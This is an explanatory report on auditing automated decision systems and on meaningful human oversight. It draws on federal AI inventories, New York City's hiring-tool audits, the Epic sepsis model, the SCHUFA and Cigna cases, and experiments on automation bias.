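The retirements may mean that the deadline worked, but the inventory does not give reasons for them. A new departmental directive that took effect in September lets the Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it does not cancel M-25-21.

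The government-wide count is less encouraging than the individual replies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorted the answers for all 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 government-wide file. Agencies reported an established independent review for 37 systems (8%), a review in progress for 90, and nothing for the other 318. A blank does not mean that no review took place, and the file may predate some of the April updates.

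The 445 also depends on which uses agencies choose to label high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that Health and Human Services gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses, compared with 23% of uses at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Health and Human Services dropped the label from a system built with the data company Palantir to analyse information about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general, an internal watchdog, told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

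In August the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). M-25-21, however, presumes that tools that screen federal applicants are high-impact.

In 2024 the GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity systems in Homeland Security's AI inventory was not AI. In February 2026 it found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information, but the entries included little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department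 and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people in each sex and race group, or scores them above the median, and uses these rates to calculate each group's impact ratio, the figure that the four-fifths rule compares with 80%.

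The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. It does not cover an employer who gives a score and an interview equal weight. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and that they have no further duty under the law if the audit reveals a disparity.

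Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The lack of audits is hard to interpret, because an employer without one may be breaking the law or may have concluded that its tool is not covered. Some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

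Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one.

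The audits were weak evidence. About three-quarters of the reports used real hiring data, but an auditor may pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Another 16% used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, even if the real tool does.

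In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Such gaps can change the ratio. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this for the published ratios and found that 70% could fall below 0.8. They accept that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

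Enforcement of the law was weaker still. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

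The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The check also left out companies that had published no audits, because the department took its list from researchers' collections of published audits.

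In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found.

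Enforcement may be changing. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget, and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Ignoring an audit that reveals a disparity has also become riskier for employers. Since December 2025, New York State's human rights law has expressly allowed claims over discriminatory effects without proof of intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

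The Comptroller has since examined the city government's own use of AI and criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outsiders published a large independent test.

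*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the cut-off the researchers tested, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, catching 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missing 1,709. Only 12% of the alerts were right, about half the rate in the benefits agency. Just 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so it rarely alerted doctors to sepsis they did not already suspect.

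Performance is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

Epic disputed the study, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggests that tests can overrate such models by counting predictions that use data created after doctors have begun to suspect an infection. The model scored 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53 when they excluded those made after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

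The Michigan researchers' own hospital had deployed Epic's model, so they had the scores and the patients' records and did not need the code. They were independent of the vendor but not of the hospital, and that combination gave them better evidence than an outside researcher could have obtained.

### The Dutch government audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent public body that examines the Dutch central government's spending and performance. It wrote a framework for judging algorithms that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and computer security. In 2022 it applied the framework to nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and published the results for parliament.

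Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks that included poor control over their performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crimes would occur. The police, the migration directorate and the national office for identity data each failed on several points.

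The Dutch Court of Audit cannot switch a system off, but it chose which systems to examine and applied the same tests to all of them. In the United States, by contrast, each agency describes its own safeguards. In a 2024 follow-up, the Court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and had entered only about 5% in the public register of algorithms.

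### The case for outside audit

Outside reviewers are most needed where a deployer has reason not to look closely. If the benefits agency's managers have promised savings, a colleague who finds the 11% wrong-flag rate has to tell them that the project is unfair. But New York's auditors were outsiders too, and many of their reports contained little information about the tools. The Michigan researchers and the Dutch auditors chose their own questions and had the records to answer them, which probably mattered more than their formal independence.

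Cost is a real objection to independent review, but any serious review has much of the same cost. The benefits agency needs 2,000 hours to recalculate the 1,000 test claims, at two hours a claim, whoever reviews the system. An outside reviewer could recheck 100 of them in another 200 hours. If the caseworkers had recorded the wrong answer for 5% of claims, a sample of 100 would contain about five of the mistakes and almost certainly reveal at least one. By comparison, the agency spends 9,800 hours a year checking wrong flags.

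Agencies and vendors also argue for secrecy because fraudsters could exploit published details of a fraud model and rivals could copy a commercial one. Those are reasons to withhold the model's inputs and weights from the public, but not from an auditor bound by confidentiality. The agency could publish how often the model wrongly flags people in each group without helping anyone cheat.

The shortage of auditors and standards is harder to overcome. Eleven firms produced the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, and three of them produced more than half. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Auditors have filled the gaps themselves.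 *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its creators' experience as auditors, adds governance and risk assessment to the required statistics, but an employer can still choose an auditor who does only the minimum.

Federal agencies lack a common standard too. In March 2026 the GAO found that the Office of Management and Budget's guidance did not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit AI that processes sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). Experts on the GAO's panel also pointed to a lack of standard performance measures.

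Because there are so few qualified auditors, it makes sense to send them first to systems that can cut off someone's income or treatment or take away their liberty, and to leave the rest to internal reviewers. The benefits agency's model would qualify for an outside audit if its flags suspended payments. If a caseworker recalculated every claim before any suspension, an internal review with an outside recheck of 100 claims might be enough.

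## When is human approval meaningful?

An internal review of the benefits agency's model is enough only if caseworkers actually recalculate each flagged claim. If a caseworker sees the flag, clicks "confirm" and opens the next file, the approval is nominal, also called rubber-stamping, and the outcome is the same as if the model had decided alone. Human involvement is meaningful when a person considers the individual case before the decision takes effect and has the authority, competence and information to change it. Several laws now depend on the distinction between nominal and meaningful involvement, but they do not all define it the same way.

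### Case approval, supervision and control over use

People can oversee an AI system at three levels.

| Form of oversight | What the person sees | What the person can change | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | One claim and its flag | The decision on that claim | A caseworker recalculates the entitlement before a letter goes out |
| Supervision of the running system | Totals, trends and alerts | Whether the system keeps running | A team leader stops all letters when daily flags jump from 26 to 90 |
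| Control over use | Test results, costs and complaints | Whether the agency uses the model at all | The official who accepted the risk withdraws the model |

A supervisor can catch a sudden fault that no caseworker would recognise from a single file. Steady errors are harder for a supervisor to see. About 20 of the agency's 26 daily flags are wrong from the first day, so a dashboard that alerts staff to changes would not reveal them. The supervisor also never considers a particular claimant, so supervision cannot turn an automated decision about that claimant into a human one.

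To control how an AI system is used, people need the power to refuse its use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

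The EDPS also distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person takes an active and substantive part, from "effective" oversight, which measurably prevents harm or improves decisions. A caseworker could study every file conscientiously and still miss most of the errors. The legal tests mostly concern whether oversight is meaningful. Researchers have tried to find out whether people who do look at the case catch the system's mistakes through experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even against the evidence.

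### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights, and in the contract and consent cases this includes letting them contest the decision with a human, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains.

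Adding a person to the process does not by itself stop a decision from being "solely" automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR, over automated deactivation of drivers' accounts. *Uber fined €825M* (IO+, 2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems deactivated accounts when they detected suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell below a threshold. The deactivation was temporary at first and became permanent if ratings stayed low, and no human took part in the decision. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate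 and says that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the benefits agency let a flag suspend payments automatically, it would be doing much the same thing to people with less income to fall back on, and would need a law that authorised it.

The SCHUFA judgment concerns the harder case, in which a human does sign. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the company refused to give details, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German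 court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had not refused the loan. The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and the case concerned two separate companies. Inside one organisation, such as the benefits agency, the question is whether the caseworker's confirmation counts as involvement. But the judgment makes a signature harder to use as a defence, because the court looked at what usually happened after a low score, not at who formally made the decision.

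In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating, according to the EDPS. The EDPS recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is operating autonomously and design the oversight accordingly.

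### The UK's Article 22A

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, and on 5 February 2026 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions do not apply to earlier decisions.

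Failing the test has different consequences in the UK and the EU. UK organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means if they provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to respond to it, human intervention, and a way to contest it. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. So an employer in Germany that wrongly believes it has human involvement may be making unlawful decisions, while an employer in the UK that makes the same mistake may only have failed to give applicants the required safeguards.

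The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, says the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because the designers finish their work long before anyone applies for the job. The ICO's draft guidance adds that the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

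The ICO published that guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May. The regulator planned to publish the final version during the summer and to keep its older guidance available until then. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, and it was still in preparation in November 2026. Anyone who relies on the draft's exact wording should first check whether a final version has replaced it.

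### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
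- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

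The list in Article 14 covers both case approval (overriding one output) and supervision (stopping the system). It does not mention time, so an agency could train its caseworkers well, give them an override button and then assign each of them 60 flags a day. Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do, whereas the test under Article 22 depends on what they did in a particular case. A system can therefore comply with Article 14 while its deployer breaches Article 22.

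These rules start only in December 2027 for listed uses, but National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises businesses to prepare now. It also notes that a recruitment tool may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

### Developers' usage policies

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models impose their own conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, insurance, medical care, migration and essential government services. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields, such as social welfare, without human supervision. Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2025, is more specific about the reviewer, requiring a qualified professional to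 check output in fields such as law, health care, insurance and employment before anyone finalises it. This requirement applies only to consumer-facing uses.

OpenAI's and Google's policies do not specify how thorough the review or supervision must be. They are also hard to enforce, since a developer might see the text a customer sends to the model but not what a caseworker does with the answer. The policies are terms between the developer and its customer, so a claimant who receives a wrongful demand usually cannot invoke them. They would not apply to a model that the benefits agency trained itself.

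### Low-scoring applicants in UK recruitment

The ICO's recruitment findings, published on the same day as the draft guidance, draw on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most employers said that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, so the tool in effect rejected those people.

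The sample was not random, and the regulator did not estimate what share of rejections were automated. Still, the findings are a reason to be cautious about surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study could also have said in good faith that they checked outputs. In a separate survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

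The ICO describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections and that these were solely automated decisions.

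Suppose 300 people apply for a job, and the tool rates 50 of them green, 100 amber and 150 red. The manager spends eight minutes on each green application and on each of 40 amber ones, rejects the other 60 amber applications unread, and spends five seconds on each red one.

| Rating | Applicants | Read properly | Rejected with a glance or unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Amber | 100 | 40 | 60 |
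| Red | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 90 | 210 |

The manager clicked the button in all 300 cases, but only 90 of the decisions had meaningful human involvement. An auditor who checked only the average time per applicant, almost two and a half minutes, might be satisfied, but the median is five seconds. Everyone who got a job or an interview was among the applicants in those 90 cases, so the people best placed to praise the process all had a proper review.

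The employer can fix this in two ways. It can have someone weigh every application, which at eight minutes each takes 40 hours instead of about 12. In an ICO example that would pass, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, also has the CVs, and then decides about each candidate. Or the employer can accept that software rejects some candidates and give them the four safeguards, including human intervention if they ask for it. The second option is more honest towards applicants and probably more realistic for large recruitment rounds, since many employers buy these tools to avoid the 40 hours.

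### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The time reviewers spend can be evidence in court, as a case against the US health insurer Cigna shows. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If they do not match, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, who can sign the denial. Internal documents showed that in two months of 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

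At that rate, the 300,000 denials took doctors about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the average, but the report also cites an internal scorecard showing that one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, this doctor would have had less than 10 seconds per claim, which is enough time to compare two codes but not to open and read a patient's file.

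In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx does seem to be a fixed list of matches and not a trained model, so many definitions of AI would not cover it. But the dispute over what a doctor's signature means would be the same if a model had picked the claims.

In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that it designed the process to speed up the approval of covered services. It says that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial only if they agreed. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that the doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that Cigna had based on medical research. Cigna also told ProPublica that the reviews take place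 after treatment and therefore do not deny anyone care. Much of the disagreement is about what the doctors had to review. A few seconds might be enough to spot a simple mismatch between the codes and the policy, but could not be enough to judge each patient's medical need individually.

The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this condition because doctors signed the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument because letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. California law also reserves such denials for licensed health professionals, and the judge noted that doctors who spent 1.2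 seconds on a request allegedly could not oversee the algorithm.

At that stage a court has to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the order does not establish that the doctors worked this way. The court let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and it removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their cases.

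The case is still undecided. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to the legal news service Law360 (Hoff, 2026). The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which needed the judge's approval, gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

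### A checklist for meaningful approval

The legal tests and the two disputes above point to six conditions for meaningful human approval. A reviewer can check each one against records and should not accept a written procedure alone as evidence.

| Condition | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides before the decision takes effect | Compare the time of the human decision with the time the payment stopped or the letter went out | Payments stop overnight and caseworkers open the files the next morning |
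| The person uses evidence beyond the score | See which records the caseworker opened, and read a sample of the written reasons | The reasons only repeat the model's output |
| The person is competent | Give caseworkers old files with known answers, including wrong flags | They cannot say what the model leaves out |
| The person has authority | Read the rules on who may clear a flag, and count how often managers reverse an override | Staff can confirm a flag alone but need a signature to clear one |
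| The person has enough time | Divide staff hours by cases, then compare the logged times for each outcome and score band | Many decisions take less time than opening the file |
| Disagreeing carries no penalty | Compare the steps, targets and appraisals for confirming and overriding, and survey staff anonymously | Staff targets count the overpayments they recover |

Approval is nominal if even one condition is not met. A well-trained caseworker with two hours for each file still cannot change the outcome without the power to clear a flag. The reviewer should also draw the sample from decisions that went against people, since the red, amber and green case shows that a sample of all decisions can make oversight look adequate.

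Time records are better evidence that an approval was nominal than that it was meaningful. A caseworker who confirms a flag after 90 seconds has not done a two-hour recalculation. A log showing two hours is less conclusive, because the caseworker may have left the file open during a break, so the reviewer also needs to know which records the caseworker opened. Some quick decisions are sound, for example when the model has flagged the same claim twice, so it helps to ask staff about a few of the fastest ones before drawing conclusions.

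Penalties for disagreeing with the system are the hardest to detect because they are rarely written down. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be correct. A caseworker who clears a flag on a claim that really was overpaid has made a personal mistake, recorded with their name and the date. Confirming a wrong flag feels safer because the model was wrong too. An agency can reduce this imbalance by requiring a written reason whether the caseworker confirms or clears a flag.

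The share of flags that caseworkers override is a useful overall check only if the agency knows how often the model is right. In the benefits agency, about three in four flags are wrong, so caseworkers who recalculate properly should clear around 4,900 of the 6,500. If they confirmed 95% instead, the agency would send 6,175 demands for repayment. At least 4,575 of those would go to people who owed nothing, because only 1,600 of the flagged claims contain an overpayment. If 95% of the model's flags were right, the same confirmation rate would be unremarkable.

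## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A caseworker may confirm a wrong flag even with the time, records and authority to clear it. In experiments, people who receive advice from an AI system usually do better than people who work alone, but they miss many of the system's errors and sometimes replace correct advice with mistakes of their own. Whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce depends mainly on what evidence they have beyond the system's data, and on whether they or the system are better at the task.

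### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system even against the evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission. For example, a caseworker might demand repayment because the system flagged a claim, even though wage records show the claim was correct. Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing because the system gave no warning, an error of omission.

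*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit instruments showed that this was wrong, but 75% of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

Some reviewers never look at evidence that contradicts the system, while others see it and follow the system anyway. At the benefits agency, a log of opened files would identify a caseworker who never opened the wage records, but not one who read them and assumed the model must be right. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, because the operator had no real chance to check.

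The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore or discount a system's advice even when it is more accurate than they are, often after seeing it make mistakes. The agency's caseworkers have good reason to be sceptical, since about three in four flags are wrong. But if they cleared every flag unread, the agency would miss all 1,600 overpayments that the model finds.

The same person can rely on an AI too little in some cases and too much in others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident about their own information. The same participants also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Someone who behaves this way may dismiss good advice in one case and fail to check bad advice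 in another.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, 9,000 of whom took part in a single experiment on identifying aircraft. Workload, time pressure and cases that are hard to verify made people rely on AI too much. Professional experience was the most consistent protection, but only a partial one. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists received wrong AI suggestions, and accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the inexperienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it.

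The review cannot show how common automation bias is, because it included only studies that looked for over-reliance. Three of these studies, including one of 124 police officers, found no general tendency to follow the system. Participants accepted advice that matched their own judgment and doubted the rest. Automation bias is usually measured by how often people agree with wrong advice, which can also count people who would have made the same mistake without it.

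### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Researchers can test whether people defer to machines in particular by giving everyone the same wrong advice and changing only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a checklist that marked its five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others read that an AI system had.

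The proposed grade was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. For the others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
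| 5, too generous | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the distance for harsh grades by 0.3 points, or 22%. The raw averages differed by only 0.2 points. For generous grades, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The teachers did badly under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. With the correct answers in front of them, teachers on average corrected only about half of the error when the grade was too harsh, and less when it was too generous. Their tendency to stay close to a proposed grade seems to have mattered more than who proposed it.

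The teachers also rated the AI less favourably than the colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI looked competent and accountable, which made teachers reluctant to correct it. This explanation is tentative because the researchers asked about these impressions only after the grading, and teachers still rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

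The effect of the AI label was strongest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences are uncertain. Each teacher graded one invented case, and no student's results depended on it. Real grading is harder because teachers have no checklist, which could make them either rely more on the AI or think more for themselves. The harsh grade is the closer parallel for the benefits agency, because a wrong flag also counts against the person concerned.

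Two smaller experiments also used deliberately wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated cases. Wrong AI advice distorted their judgments, and Romeo and Conti report that the effect was larger when participants saw the advice before forming their own view. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free answers. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

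### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to notice than a wrong grade because it often shows only in the pattern of many decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment on whether professionals would prevent it. The researchers recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

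The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much money to return to a lender. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

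Without AI, the professionals chose women more often than comparable men. This difference disappeared with the fair model and reversed with the discriminatory model. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals followed both models to the same extent.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion. But the discriminatory model still changed who was chosen, so a reviewer can reject most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with and without AI.

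The experiment is a limited test of oversight because it rewarded professionals for choosing good performers and did not ask them to look for discrimination. They had only the six characteristics shown on the screen, with no interview or references. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

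### More use, less accuracy

Adding a reviewer can also change how willing people are to use a system. For *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment at ETH Zurich with 292 participants, mostly students. Participants predicted how 20 American school pupils had ranked in a maths test. They could choose to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could change it first.

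Letting participants change the model's prediction raised the share who chose the model from 66% to 73%. It also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. The increase in error is small, about 3%, but the participants' changes were supposed to reduce it.

These participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not rubber-stamping them. However, they changed the least accurate quarter of predictions slightly less often than the others (60% against 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 points against 11.3).

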